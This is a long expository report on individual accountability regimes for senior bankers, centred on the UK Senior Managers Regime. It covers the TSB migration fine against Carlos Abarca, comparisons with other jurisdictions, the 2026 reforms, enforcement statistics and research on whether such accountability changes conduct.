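The claim is stronger from the victim's position. The maintainer could not have found the operator by trying harder, and a Robodebt recipient had no access to the draft legal advice. A refused policyholder can't rewrite the supplier's contract or find out who proposed the launch, but the insurer's board can do both.

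## How personal accountability regimes for bankers work

A regulator can make every firm in an industry decide, before anything goes wrong, which executive will answer for what. The UK did this for its banks in March 2016, and Australia, Singapore and Ireland later adopted similar individual accountability regimes. They did so largely because supervisors had found, after the 2008 financial crisis, that they could seldom hold a senior banker to account.

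### Why regulators could not reach senior bankers

The cash that British taxpayers put into rescuing banks peaked at £133 billion. In the summer of 2012 it came out that bankers had been rigging Libor, a benchmark interest rate, and Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, with members from both Houses, to examine the industry's standards. The commission's report, *Changing banking for good* (2013), concluded that top bankers had escaped responsibility by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions, and that regulators had rarely managed to get through this "accountability firewall".

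Lord Turnbull, a member of the commission, told the House of Lords in December 2013 that only one senior banker had paid a fine over the crisis and that regulators had acted against no chief executive (Parallel Parliament, *Banking*, 2013). He wanted to end the "Macavity defence", in which bankers said that they didn't know or weren't there. The name comes from T. S. Eliot's cat, who is never at the scene of the crime.

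The Financial Services Authority, the regulator at the time, fined Peter Cummings £500,000 and banned him from some roles in the industry. Cummings had run corporate lending at the failed bank HBOS. Andrew Green, a barrister who later reviewed the regulator's decisions, found that its enforcement staff had investigated no other former senior manager of HBOS over the bank's failure. The regulator publicly censured Bank of Scotland, the part of HBOS that made the loans, but did not fine it.

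The law already required people to get regulators' approval for important jobs, and about 35,000 people at banks and large investment firms had it. But regulators mostly checked them when they entered these jobs, and nobody had to record what each person was responsible for. After a failure, investigators therefore had to work out who had been in charge, often from committee minutes.

Fining the firm was easier than holding individuals responsible. *When the music stops* (Oliveira, Walters and Zamil, 2023), a study for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, cites an estimate that the world's largest financial institutions paid about $394 billion in fines between 2009 and 2020. Shareholders bore the cost, so executives could readily agree to a fine as long as nobody held them personally responsible.

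### The parts of the UK regime

Two regulators run the UK's Senior Managers Regime. The FCA supervises how firms treat customers and markets. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England, supervises the safety and soundness of banks and insurers.

The regime begins with a list of jobs that regulators call senior management functions, such as chief executive and chair of the board. A firm needs a regulator's approval before it appoints anyone to one of them. A catch-all function covers any executive who is the most senior person in charge of an area but holds no other function on the list, so a firm can't exempt a manager by inventing a job title. Non-executive directors are generally not covered unless they chair the board or one of its key committees. HM Treasury's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2015) estimated that about 3,100 people at banks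 and large investment firms would count as senior managers, less than a tenth of the number regulators had previously approved.

The regulators also prescribe responsibilities that a firm must give to its senior managers. One is making sure the firm follows the PRA's rules on outsourcing.

Each senior manager has a Statement of Responsibilities, which records what that person answers for. The firm also keeps a responsibilities map showing how it divides responsibility among its managers. A regulator can use the statement to question one executive, and the map to find out whether an area of the business has no owner or too many. The commission intended responsibility to stay with the named person even after that person delegates the work or a committee makes the decision. An executive still has to explain what they did about a committee's decision.

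Conduct rules set basic standards of behavior for nearly everyone at the firm except ancillary staff, such as caterers. Senior managers must follow additional rules. Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2, for example, requires them to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulation.

Some staff below the senior managers have jobs in which they could seriously harm the firm or its customers. The firm must certify at least once a year that each of them is fit for the job, and regulators do not vet them. The Treasury expected this certification to cover about 32,000 people at banks and large investment firms.

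The duty of responsibility connects a manager's name to a penalty. A regulator can act against a senior manager if three things are true:

- The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
- The breach happened in the part of the business for which that manager was responsible.
- The manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent it.

A regulator can also act against someone who broke a conduct rule or was knowingly involved in the firm's breach. It can fine people, restrict what they do or ban them from the industry. Parliament separately made it a crime for a senior manager to make a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail.

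The reasonable steps test concerns what the manager did, so a bad result alone does not prove a breach. Oliveira and colleagues identify the test as the main difficulty for supervisors, who must decide what counts as reasonable and how much blame a senior executive deserves for a failure that someone else directly caused.

### Who has to prove what

The regime nearly began with the burden of proof on managers. Under the law that Parliament passed in 2013, once a regulator showed that a firm had broken a rule in a manager's area, the manager would have been liable unless they could show that they had taken reasonable steps. Venkata (2016) points out in *A change of heart* that the commission had recommended this reverse burden of proof, and that the government, the PRA and the FCA had all supported it.

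In October 2015, less than five months before the UK's Senior Managers Regime began, the Treasury dropped a rule that would have made managers prove they had taken reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. The regulator now has to prove that the firm committed a breach, that the manager was responsible for the area where it happened, and that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

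The Treasury's stated reason was that it planned to extend the regime from banks to the whole financial industry. Most of the firms it would add were much smaller and simpler than banks, and the Treasury considered the presumption disproportionate for them. Some credit unions, which the regime already covered, had volunteers as senior managers. The Treasury also wanted a single standard, so that firms would compete on equal terms and could not gain by moving business to a more lightly regulated part of the industry.

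The argument about size is persuasive for a credit union, but it doesn't explain why executives at the largest banks should benefit too. The Treasury could have kept the presumption for them and accepted two standards. It preferred a single standard, so the executives who least needed protection got as much of it as credit union volunteers.

The change matters most when records are sparse, as some insurers' claims minutes were in the FCA's 2025 review. Under the presumption, a manager whose minutes recorded no questions or decisions would have needed other evidence that they had acted. Now the regulator has to build a case that the manager failed to act, and the gap in the minutes is only part of that case.

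Statements of Responsibilities still make the regulator's job easier. Lawyers argued in CMS Law-Now's *Investigations and enforcement column* (2015) that a manager with a clear statement will find it difficult to deny responsibility for an area, so cases will depend on the steps the manager took. According to Out-Law's *Bankers' 'presumption of responsibility' removed from senior managers' regime* (2015), David Heffron of the law firm Pinsent Masons expected those steps to face tough questioning whoever had the burden of proof.

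### Carlos Abarca and the TSB migration

TSB is a British bank that separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 and became part of the Spanish bank Sabadell in 2015. Its systems still ran on Lloyds' platform, and it decided to move its roughly 5.2 million customers to a new one, which Sabadell's IT subsidiaries, known together as SABIS, would build and run. Carlos Abarca, who joined TSB as chief information officer in October 2015, would supervise the Spanish part of SABIS, where he had previously been chief executive.

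The regime's required documents defined what Abarca was accountable for. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023), he held the catch-all function from the day the regime began. His Statement of Responsibilities covered TSB's information technology and the design and management of the migration. The bank's responsibilities map made him accountable for carrying the migration out. He shared responsibility for outsourcing with another senior manager, and his share included the relationship with SABIS.

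Abarca's responsibility also extended beyond the technology to its effects on customers, at least on paper. In TSB's risk register, he owned the risk that the migration would make the bank's operations unstable and lead to "poor customer outcomes".

SABIS depended on 85 subcontractors, with which TSB had no direct contracts. In October 2017 TSB's chief risk officer told the board that the bank still could not understand the full risk it was taking on, including from these companies. TSB was already having problems with the services it had moved to the new platform, including the mobile app and cash machines. Abarca did not ensure that TSB formally reassessed whether SABIS could deliver the rest.

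On April 4, 2018, less than three weeks before the main migration, SABIS asked its four most critical subcontractors to confirm that they were ready. Three had replied by the next day, when SABIS wrote to Abarca that it felt comfortable. The fourth replied on April 10, while the board was meeting to decide whether to give up its fallback of having another company run a copy of Lloyds' platform.

All but one of these letters mentioned unfinished tests or tasks. The PRA regarded them partly as statements of good intention, when TSB needed facts about what the companies had completed. Abarca did not check whether SABIS had critically examined its subcontractors' answers, and he did not ask for an updated letter before the board's decision.

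The board made that decision on April 18 using a 972-page memo in which the executives certified that their departments were ready. Their statements were identical, except that Abarca had added a paragraph about SABIS that ended, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." SABIS's letter was in an online data room but not in the board's papers, so the directors relied on Abarca's word.

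TSB moved its customers over the weekend of April 20–22. The data arrived intact, but the platform began to fail almost immediately, and by then going back was practically impossible. The failures disrupted online, mobile and telephone banking and all 550 branches, and affected about 1.9 million customers. TSB did not return to normal until December 10. According to Geldards' *TSB fined £48.65m by the FCA and PRA for operational resilience failings*, TSB received 225,492 complaints in just under a year and paid £32.7 million in redress.

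#### What the PRA found

The PRA and the FCA penalized the bank first. In December 2022 they fined TSB £48.65 million, with £29.75 million going to the FCA and £18.9 million to the PRA, the Bank of England announced. The PRA attributed the breach to TSB relying too heavily on SABIS because the two companies belonged to the same group.

The PRA's case against Abarca followed in April 2023, almost five years after the migration. It rested on Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2, which uses the same reasonable steps test as the duty of responsibility. The direct causes of the outage were mostly faults in configuration, capacity and coding, which Abarca had not personally introduced. But the PRA found that he had contributed significantly to the disruption, and that his conduct fell outside "the range of reasonable responses for a CIO in his position". The contract required SABIS to manage its subcontractors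 properly, but TSB also had to check that SABIS was doing so.

Some of the evidence favored Abarca. He had been instrumental in postponing the migration from November 2017, when TSB was not ready. The PRA accepted that he had always believed the bank would not migrate until it was ready. It did not find that he had acted dishonestly, recklessly or in deliberate breach of the rules, but a manager can fail the reasonable steps test while acting honestly.

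The PRA based the fine on Abarca's income of £777,357 in the tax year before the migration. It took 15% of that, about £116,600, to reflect the seriousness of the breach, and made no adjustment for aggravating or mitigating factors or for deterrence. Abarca then received a 30% discount for settling early, which reduced the fine to £81,620, about 10.5% of that income.

Because Abarca settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's view of what he should have done. The case was also easier than many because his responsibilities and his assurance to the board were both in writing. A manager who had said nothing about SABIS might have been harder to penalize, even though the board would have been no better off.

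#### What happened to the chief executive

Paul Pester, TSB's chief executive, left in September 2018 with nearly £1.7 million, about 20 times Abarca's fine. According to RTÉ's *TSB boss walks away with nearly £1.7m after quitting following IT crisis*, this was made up of £1.2 million in severance pay and a bonus from before Sabadell's takeover. TSB had frozen his other performance-related pay during the investigations. Parliament's Treasury Committee had already called for his removal, mainly over what its chair described as "complacent and misleading public communications".

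Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, told a parliamentary hearing that Pester's resignation proved the regime was effective, according to Risk.net's *People moves*. TSB's chair, Richard Meddings, said that Pester left by mutual agreement, that he was not the "fall guy" and that his departure reflected no individual responsibility for the failure. If so, the resignation was weak evidence for the regime, since nobody had held Pester accountable. Even if pressure from the regime led him to resign, as Carney implied, there was no finding about what he had done wrong. Abarca's fine was smaller than Pester's payout, but it came with a published explanation that other executives could learn from.

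### How other countries do it

Oliveira and colleagues compared six jurisdictions and found three with a separate individual accountability regime for banks: the UK, Australia and Singapore. All three use a reasonable steps test and require firms to allocate responsibilities to senior executives, write a statement of each executive's responsibilities and map responsibilities across the firm. Only the UK prescribes particular responsibilities that firms must allocate and holds senior executives to higher conduct standards than other staff.

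Hong Kong has no separate accountability regime for banks but comes closest to having one. Ireland, which was not in the comparison, began applying its own regime in July 2024.

| Place | Who is covered | What firms must map | Sanctions on individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Senior executives and directors, including non-executives, of banks, insurers and pension funds | At larger firms, a statement for each person and a map of the firm | Disqualification and loss of deferred bonuses |
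| Hong Kong | Bank executives, through ordinary supervision; at securities firms, a named manager in charge of each core function | At securities firms, a chart showing the managers in charge | The securities regulator can reprimand, fine, suspend or ban |
| Singapore | Senior managers, but not non-executive directors, and staff who could cause material harm | Each senior manager's responsibilities and the firm's management structure | The guidelines are not binding law, but the regulator can reprimand people or ban them from the industry |
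| Ireland | Senior executives and directors, including non-executives, of banks, insurers and some investment firms | A statement for each person and a map of the firm | Fines of up to €1 million and disqualification |

The biggest differences are in the last column. Three of the six authorities that Oliveira and colleagues studied could not directly fine an individual. They think every regime ultimately depends on whether supervisors are willing to act against senior bankers.

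The United States relies on its general powers over banks. Supervisors judge bankers by their legal duties of care and loyalty to the bank and by a definition of "actionable misconduct". These powers reach more people than the other five systems, since they cover ordinary staff and outsiders such as major shareholders as well as executives. But US banks do not have to write statements of responsibilities, and no reasonable steps rule connects an executive to a failure in their area. A US supervisor may therefore find it easier to penalize a trader who broke the rules than the executive who should have noticed. The country's reputation for being harsher comes more from its prosecutors. In the 2013 debate, Lord Turnbull doubted that London's bankers would flee tighter rules for "the land of the orange jumpsuit and the perp walk". Prosecutors need evidence of a crime, though, whereas the UK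 regime allowed regulators to fine Abarca for poor supervision.

### The 2026 reforms

In July 2025 the UK government and the two regulators said they aimed to halve the burden the country's regime places on firms while keeping individual accountability strong. The government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), published in April, sets out its final plans for changing the law.

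| Part of the regime | The law now | The government's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing senior managers | A regulator must approve each one in advance, within three months | For some roles, the firm checks the candidate and notifies the regulator; the deadline for other approvals falls to two months |
| Certification | Firms must certify staff every year | Remove it from the statute and let regulators write a lighter replacement |
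| Statements of Responsibilities | The statute sets out how firms must provide and update them | Leave the requirements to regulators' rules |
| Conduct rules | Firms must train staff and report disciplinary action over breaches | Leave training and reporting to regulators' rules |

Certification attracted the most criticism. Firms told the government that they had to do thousands of assessments a year and that the certificate had become a formality. A small minority of respondents said that certification supports accountability below the top level, and that without it standards could vary between firms. The 58 responses came mostly from financial firms and their trade associations, which bear the costs of the regime, so the responses are better evidence of the burden on firms than of what customers might lose.

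Much of the package moves requirements from acts of Parliament into the regulators' rulebooks. This will reduce the burden on firms only if the regulators then require less, and some firms worry that the regulators will recreate the old requirements. The plans do not change the reasonable steps test, and a senior manager appointed by notification will have the same duties as one approved by a regulator.

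The change to Statements of Responsibilities could make it harder to identify who was in charge of a large project. Many respondents objected to updating the documents for minor or temporary changes, such as interim cover or a new reporting line. That is reasonable, but large projects are temporary too. The PRA could identify Abarca quickly because his statement and TSB's map specifically covered the migration. If new rules let firms leave projects out, investigators may have to rely on emails and minutes instead. The same would apply to a project to install an AI system.

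The regulators changed some of their own rules in April 2026. In October they proposed a significant cut in the number of roles that face enhanced checks, according to the Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026).

Changing the statute requires an act of Parliament. The Financial Services and Markets Bill started in the House of Lords, where a committee warned in June that it could make the regulators' own accountability to Parliament redundant (Professional Adviser, *Lords warns financial services bill could weaken regulators' accountability*, 2026). The bill reached the House of Commons on September 15 and was still there on November 27 (UK Parliament, *Financial Services and Markets Bill*, 2026). The government has promised to time the repeal of certification to match the regulators' replacement rules, so firms must keep certifying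 their staff every year until then.

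## Whether personal accountability changed conduct in banks

Bankers who work under individual accountability regimes mostly say the rules improved behavior, and firms changed how they hand over jobs and deal with regulators. None of the main studies measured whether banks treated customers better. Regulators have penalized so few senior managers that people disagree about whether the threat of a penalty has any effect.

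### What bankers told researchers

Most of the evidence comes from asking the people the rules apply to. The FCA's 2019 *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report* relies on interviews, and the PRA's 2020 *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* included a survey of banks and insurers. In *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?*, Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh (2023) studied Australia's first accountability regime, the Banking Executive Accountability Regime, which took effect at the largest banks in July 2018.

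| Study | Who answered | Who ran it | Main answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA, 2019 | 45 people, at 15 banks and building societies and at trade associations and regulators | The regulator | Senior managers could explain what they were accountable for, but many firms often could not say what a conduct breach would look like in their business |
| PRA, 2020 | 120 of the 140 firms invited | The regulator | 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms saw better behavior in the industry; 83% of senior managers saw better working practices in themselves and close colleagues |
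| Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh, 2023 | A survey, and 41 interviews with accountable executives and people who report to them, across 15 organizations | University researchers | Executives felt more accountable and managed risk more diligently |

Only 20 firms ignored the PRA's survey. If the senior managers at all of them had seen no improvement, about 79% of those invited would still have reported one, so the missing answers don't matter much. A more serious problem is that the managers who answered had a reason to report improvement. At each firm, the PRA put one set of questions to the senior manager responsible for implementing the regime. A manager who replied that nothing had improved would have been admitting poor work to a regulator with power over their career. The PRA itself urged some caution about a survey of regulated firms by their regulator.

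The FCA's interviews have the same weakness. The FCA chose the firms and did not check what people said against documents. UK Finance, the British banks' trade association, gathered the views of 60 senior managers at 25 institutions in 2019. The regulator did not gather these views, but they are still the industry's account of its own behavior.

The Australian researchers had no power over the bankers they interviewed, and they also spoke to people who report to the executives and can see whether the boss behaves differently. *Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line* (Canestrari-Soh, 2021), an earlier summary of the research, reported that decisions got made and problems got resolved, and that committees showed less groupthink because members knew that individuals would answer for the result. Banks that adopted the regime more enthusiastically improved their risk governance more.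 This is consistent with the regime working, but well-run banks may simply have been more enthusiastic about it.

Bank employees are a better source because they have no regime of their own to defend. The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, asks staff at its member firms each year whether senior leaders take responsibility, especially if things go wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. The PRA cites this as independent support, and it is the only figure here that compares two dates. But the survey has no comparison group, and its mix of employees changed as more joined.

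All these answers also date from the first few years of the regimes. They can't show whether the effects lasted.

### What firms changed

Firms' answers about particular procedures are more believable than their general praise because the answers differ, and firms that only wanted to please the PRA would probably have praised everything. In the PRA's survey, 94% of firms said the regime had improved handovers between senior staff and 79% said it had made board responsibilities clearer. Only 47% reported better whistleblowing procedures, and 17% reported a good effect on keeping staff. Better handovers could ease the part of the problem of many hands that comes from staff leaving.

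Regulators also changed how they worked. About 70% of the PRA's own supervisors said in 2019 that the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. After meeting a firm, supervisors increasingly wrote to ask it to name the senior manager who would deal with a particular risk. Sam Woods, who runs the PRA, said in a 2018 speech that it would ask which senior manager was "on the hook" for each of its priorities. Under Bovens's definition this is already a form of accountability, provided the supervisor can act on a bad answer. The PRA's examples of these risks are capital, credit, liquidity and operations, so a customer's loss would come up mainly when a system failed.

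The reports firms must file give a weaker impression than the survey. A firm must tell the regulators when it disciplines someone for breaking a conduct rule, whether by a formal warning, suspension, dismissal or pay cut. In the roughly four and a half years to October 2020, the PRA received 16 of these reports about senior managers, who held roughly 7,850 posts in total, and 104 about certified staff. The PRA called the numbers modest. Either bankers rarely broke the rules or firms rarely reported it when they did.

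Pay records make it plausible that firms under-reported breaches of the conduct rules. Between 2014 and 2018, firms told the PRA of nearly 400 serious events after which they cut a responsible person's variable pay. The 120 reports of conduct-rule breaches look few by comparison, although the periods overlap only in part and a banker can lose a bonus for bad risk management without breaking a conduct rule. The PRA could not show that the regime had made pay cuts larger or more frequent, because its bonus rules predated the regime by some years.

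The screening of new senior managers is hard to judge for a similar reason. In the year to September 2020, firms made 1,360 applications and withdrew 98. The PRA had never formally rejected anyone by then, because a firm can withdraw a candidate before the decision. Some of the 98 were probably unsuitable, but candidates also drop out for other reasons.

Reviewers can tell from documents whether a named manager did anything. The FCA could do so from claims minutes in its 2025 review of insurers, which had by then been under the regime for more than six years. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority's 2020 review also dealt with process, in this case how banks had put Australia's regime into practice.

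Keller and Kokkinis (2022) also warn about this kind of evidence in *The senior managers and certification regime in financial firms*. The two legal scholars examined the law, enforcement cases and research on organizational culture, but did not survey anyone. They expect the regime to help regulators supervise a firm's culture, but they see a risk that firms will treat compliance as proof of a good culture and measure that culture by ticking boxes.

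### What happened to customers

None of the studies above measures conduct by comparing upheld complaints, compensation paid or penalties against firms before and after a regime began. A simple comparison would also be hard to interpret, because governments and banks were making many other changes at the same time.

In Britain, most of the firms that spoke to the FCA had begun to work on their culture before March 2016. Their reasons included past misconduct, new rules on bankers' pay, and ring-fencing, which required large banks to separate their everyday banking from riskier business.

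The Australian regime began while a Royal Commission was investigating misconduct in the country's financial industry. The Australian Banking Association's *Royal Commission One Year On* (2020) lists what banks did afterward, including new rules for debt collection and extra care for vulnerable customers. Several banks had also sold, or were selling, their wealth management, insurance and advice businesses. A bank that sells its advice business will receive fewer complaints about bad advice even if its executives behave no differently.

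The staggered start dates could help separate these causes. In the UK the rules reached banks in March 2016, insurers in December 2018 and most other financial firms in December 2019. In Australia they reached the largest banks in July 2018 and the rest a year later. Suppose upheld complaints fell by 12% at British banks between 2015 and 2018, and by 9% at investment advisers, which the regime did not yet cover. If complaints would otherwise have fallen equally in both groups, the regime accounts for the 3-point difference. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a growing economy.

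Comparing banks with firms that came under the accountability rules later would not remove every other influence on conduct. Ring-fencing affected large banks but not advisers. Insurers' top staff came under a similar interim regime before 2018, which makes insurers a less useful comparison group. The remaining firms joined three months before the pandemic disrupted most of their business. In Australia, the gap between the first and later groups was only a year, and the Royal Commission was still sitting for much of it. Firms also prepare before a law takes effect, which makes it hard to date the start of any change.

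A regime that works might raise recorded misconduct for a while, if nervous managers look harder and report more. Comparisons of this kind also can't show much about rare disasters. TSB's failed migration came two years after the regime began, with a named executive in charge of it, so the regime doesn't prevent every such failure. It would take decades of cases to establish whether it prevents some of them.

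### How many senior managers regulators have penalized

The published counts cover different periods and can't be added together. MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* reports figures that the consultancy Bovill obtained through a freedom of information request in 2020. The FCA had opened 34 investigations under the regime, closed 11 without action and imposed one fine. Keller and Kokkinis write that 23 of the same 34 investigations led to enforcement action. That looks like a misreading, since 23 is the number left after subtracting the 11 closed cases, and all but one of those 23 would still have been open.

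By 2024 the FCA had closed 35 of the 68 investigations it had opened since 2017, and only two people had received final notices, according to City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management*. In November 2024 the FCA reported that it had closed 32 cases against senior managers since the start of 2022. Two ended in a fine or public censure, 28 ended in no formal action, and the other two were no longer counted because the FCA had stopped pursuing the alleged breaches of the regime. Another 23 cases were open, and the FCA had opened only one new case that year.

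The FCA also listed the main issue in each of the 23 open cases. Seven concerned honesty, integrity and reputation, three concerned failings as a senior manager, and three concerned systems and controls. By July 2025 it had 22 open investigations into suspected breaches of the conduct rules, according to Mondaq's *FCA enforcement end of term report* (2025).

Six of the cases that have become public stand out. The Upper Tribunal in the table is the court that hears challenges to the regulators' decisions.

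| Person | Conduct | Sanction | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jes Staley, chief executive of Barclays | Mishandled a whistleblower's letter that raised issues about Staley | Fine | Final, 2018 |
| Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of TSB | Did not check properly that a supplier was ready | £81,620 | Final, 2023 |
| Kristo Käärmann, chief executive of the payments company Wise | Took more than seven months to tell the FCA about a personal tax penalty | £350,000 | Final, 2024 |
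| Jes Staley, again | Approved a misleading letter to the FCA | £1.1 million and a ban from senior posts | Final, 2025 |
| Crispin Odey, hedge fund manager | Obstructed his firm's handling of sexual harassment allegations against him | Lifetime ban; the FCA had also proposed a £1.8 million fine | Ban upheld, 2026 |
| Carlos Fuenmayor, chief executive of BancTrust | Did not tell the FCA about action by US and Venezuelan authorities | £99,600 | Before the Upper Tribunal |

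The details of the Käärmann and Fuenmayor cases come from Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor*. The proposed fine for Odey comes from Mondaq's *FCA Enforcement Watch and beyond* (2026), and the outcome comes from Prickett's *FCA warns firms to tighten non-financial misconduct compliance* (2026).

Four named people had received final sanctions more than ten years after the regime began. The total may be slightly higher, because the FCA did not name the two people it had fined or censured since 2022.

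Only Abarca's case was about failing to supervise other people's work. Keller and Kokkinis noted in 2022 that regulators had acted only against managers' own misconduct, although the regime's main purpose was to make managers answer for what happens beneath them. Latham & Watkins, a law firm that defends such cases, wrote in *Impactful Deterrence and Doing the Right Thing* (2026) that the industry is still waiting for an instructive case on the duty of responsibility. Abarca's settlement was under a conduct rule, so it does not completely fill that gap.

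### The Staley case

Staley is the best-known person to lose a career under the regime. In 2018, while running Barclays, he paid a fine for his response to a whistleblower's letter but kept his job.

The second case began with a question about the financier Jeffrey Epstein, a convicted sex offender. Barclays sent the FCA a letter, which Staley had approved, saying that he and Epstein did not have a close relationship. The FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025) describes emails in which Staley called Epstein one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends. The letter was also misleading about when they had last been in contact.

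Staley challenged the FCA's decision, but the Upper Tribunal ruled against him on June 26, 2025, finding that he had been reckless in approving the letter. Recklessness about whether a statement is true can amount to a lack of integrity even without an intent to lie. According to the FCA's final notice, issued that July, he had broken the conduct rules on integrity and openness with regulators, and the rule that senior managers must disclose what a regulator would expect to know.

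The tribunal reduced Staley's fine from £1.8 million to £1.1 million. Barclays had imposed part of the consequence itself by deciding, after the FCA's original decision, not to give him deferred shares he might otherwise have received. CMS's *Upper Tribunal Decision/FCA* (2025) explains that the tribunal took this into account.

The FCA could prove this case without working out who inside Barclays had done what, because it had the letter, the emails and a chief executive who had approved the text. A case about harm to customers needs evidence of how a decision passed through several departments and what a competent manager would have done at each point. A senior manager may therefore reasonably conclude that misleading the regulator is riskier than supervising badly.

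In June, the FCA proposed higher fines on individuals after tribunals had cut several, including Staley's, according to Umesh's *FCA seeks stronger powers to raise fines on individuals* (2026). It changed its penalty policy on November 30, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA raises minimum market abuse penalty to £150,000* (2026). The new minimum applies to market abuse, such as insider dealing, so it would not have increased the fine on an executive like Abarca.

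### A deterrent or an empty threat

Latham & Watkins report that regulators have acknowledged the regime has worked better as a deterrent than as a source of fines. On this view, managers take more care when they know their name is on a document, so fewer of them deserve a penalty, and a low number of penalties would be a sign of success. The PRA says it uses the regime mainly through supervision and keeps enforcement for significant failures.

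WealthBriefing draws the opposite conclusion, taking the low number of cases as a sign that the regime has not deterred senior managers from breaking the rules. It also complains that the FCA has closed too many investigations without action. The odds of facing an investigation are small. The FCA said in an early answer that the regime covered 811 banks, building societies and credit unions, 546 insurers and about 48,000 other firms. Sixty-eight investigations over seven years is about ten a year across more than 49,000 firms. Many of those firms are tiny, though, and regulators concentrate on the large ones.

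The number of penalties is consistent with both readings, which differ over how much misconduct there was to punish. A useful test would be to list every firm that regulators have penalized for a breach since 2016 and check how often they also acted against the manager responsible for the area where it occurred. The absence of penalties would be fair if most of those managers had taken reasonable steps, but it would support WealthBriefing's reading if regulators never investigated them or gave up.

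The 28 cases the FCA closed without formal action are just as ambiguous. The managers may have done nothing wrong, or the evidence may have been too thin. Long investigations may also have made it harder for the FCA to act, since those that closed in 2023–24 lasted 42 months on average.

Findings from Australia suggest that visible consequences affect how banks behave. When a money-laundering scandal hit the bank Westpac in late 2019, other banks reviewed their own controls and spent more on them. Canestrari-Soh describes strong fear among executives who saw their peers face shame and financial loss. By February 2021 the regulator had not brought a case under the accountability regime, but Westpac's chief executive and chairman had left under pressure from the scandal, and boards and investors seemed ready to impose consequences themselves. Canestrari-Soh expected that the effect might fade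 as memories of the scandal did.

There are signs that the effect has faded in Britain. Some firms told the FCA that an early culture of fear had largely gone by 2019, and the PRA found that initial nervousness had eased. People may have relaxed because they understood the rules better or because they noticed that the rules were rarely enforced. If the good behavior of the first years depended on fear, a decade with few cases is likely to have weakened it. The surveys that could have detected this stopped in 2020.

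The FCA says it now takes fewer cases and aims to finish more of them. Across all its enforcement work, not only cases against senior managers, it took action in 20 of the 36 cases it closed in 2025–26 (56%), compared with 34 of 81 (42%) the year before, according to Linklaters' *FCA releases latest stats on enforcement* (2026). Of the 23 cases it opened between June and December 2025, six were solely about individuals, which Latham & Watkins think may point to more action against senior managers.

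### Side effects

Half the firms in the PRA's survey thought the regime had made the industry more risk-averse. Some attributed this partly to uncertainty about what they had to document. Managers write more down because the reasonable steps test rewards those who can prove what they did. In the Australian interviews, the most common complaint was about the work of documenting those steps.

Some of this paperwork is useful. A record that the head of claims asked for a recheck of refused claims, received the result and changed the threshold would help the next head of claims as well as an investigator. A file of emails kept only to show that the manager "raised concerns" helps only the manager. The surveys did not separate the two kinds, so how much of the paperwork is wasted is unknown.

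The FCA found that firms had tightened their approval of new products, which may have made them more cautious about innovation. It did not consider this a bad result if firms got the balance right. If a bank wants to let an AI system approve loans, a slower and stricter review of that system might protect applicants. It could equally delay a system that would have treated them better than the staff do.

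Most firms (83%) told the PRA that the regime had not made any senior post hard to fill, although people had worried before it started that nobody would want the jobs. A few firms did have trouble filling the head of operations post, which a technology owner would usually hold, because its duties are so broad that candidates hesitated. Some people also found it hard to recruit from information technology and digital services, partly because technical skills are in strong demand. Some firms saw fewer candidates for non-executive directorships, because other industries offer similar seats without the regulatory exposure.

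The Australian researchers found little evidence of excessive fear, or of difficulty in recruiting and keeping executives. But they interviewed only people who had accepted the posts, so they would have missed anyone the regime had put off.

References between employers can give people a reason to hide mistakes that their firm needs to hear about. A firm that hires a senior manager or certified employee must ask previous employers about the person's conduct over the past six years, to stop people with bad records from moving quietly between firms. But firms told the PRA that they were nervous about hiring anyone with an adverse comment, and employees knew that one recorded mistake could damage their career. The PRA suggested checking whether some references had become unnecessarily punitive.

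The UK government's 2026 reforms target the administrative side of personal accountability in banks. The government concluded that several statutory requirements do not further improve governance or conduct. It based this conclusion partly on testimony from firms, which the favorable surveys also relied on.

### Judging the decision or the result

Psychologists have tested some of these effects in experiments by telling people that they will have to justify their choices. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that accountability improves thinking only under certain conditions. People examine their own reasoning more critically if they know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate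 reason to ask, and care about accuracy and how people reached the decision. When people know the audience's opinion, they tend to adopt it. If they learn only after committing themselves that they will be questioned, they mostly defend what they did.

Researchers distinguish process accountability, where people are judged on how they decided, from outcome accountability, where they are judged on how things turned out. In a 1992 experiment by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw, participants had put money into a disappointing product and had to decide whether to invest more. Those who expected to be judged on their method were less inclined to keep backing the product than those who expected to be judged on the result. A person who answers only for results has a motive to continue until the earlier choice looks right.

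The reasonable steps test is a form of process accountability, so on this evidence its design is sound. Many senior managers told the FCA that they were unsure what reasonable steps meant and wanted more guidance, but the FCA replied that an exhaustive list was neither possible nor helpful. The test's design helps to explain this disagreement. With a full list, managers would have known exactly what the FCA wanted and could have complied without thinking about the risks in their own business. Leaving the test vague seems to have caused some of the defensive paperwork.

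Later research gives more support to judging people by their results. Welton Chang, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), randomly assigned more than 1,000 people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to answer for their process, their accuracy, both or neither. Accountable forecasters did better than the others. Those who answered for accuracy beat those who answered for process, and the gap grew over time. Process accountability, however, made people better at sharing what they knew. Answering for both gave some of each benefit.

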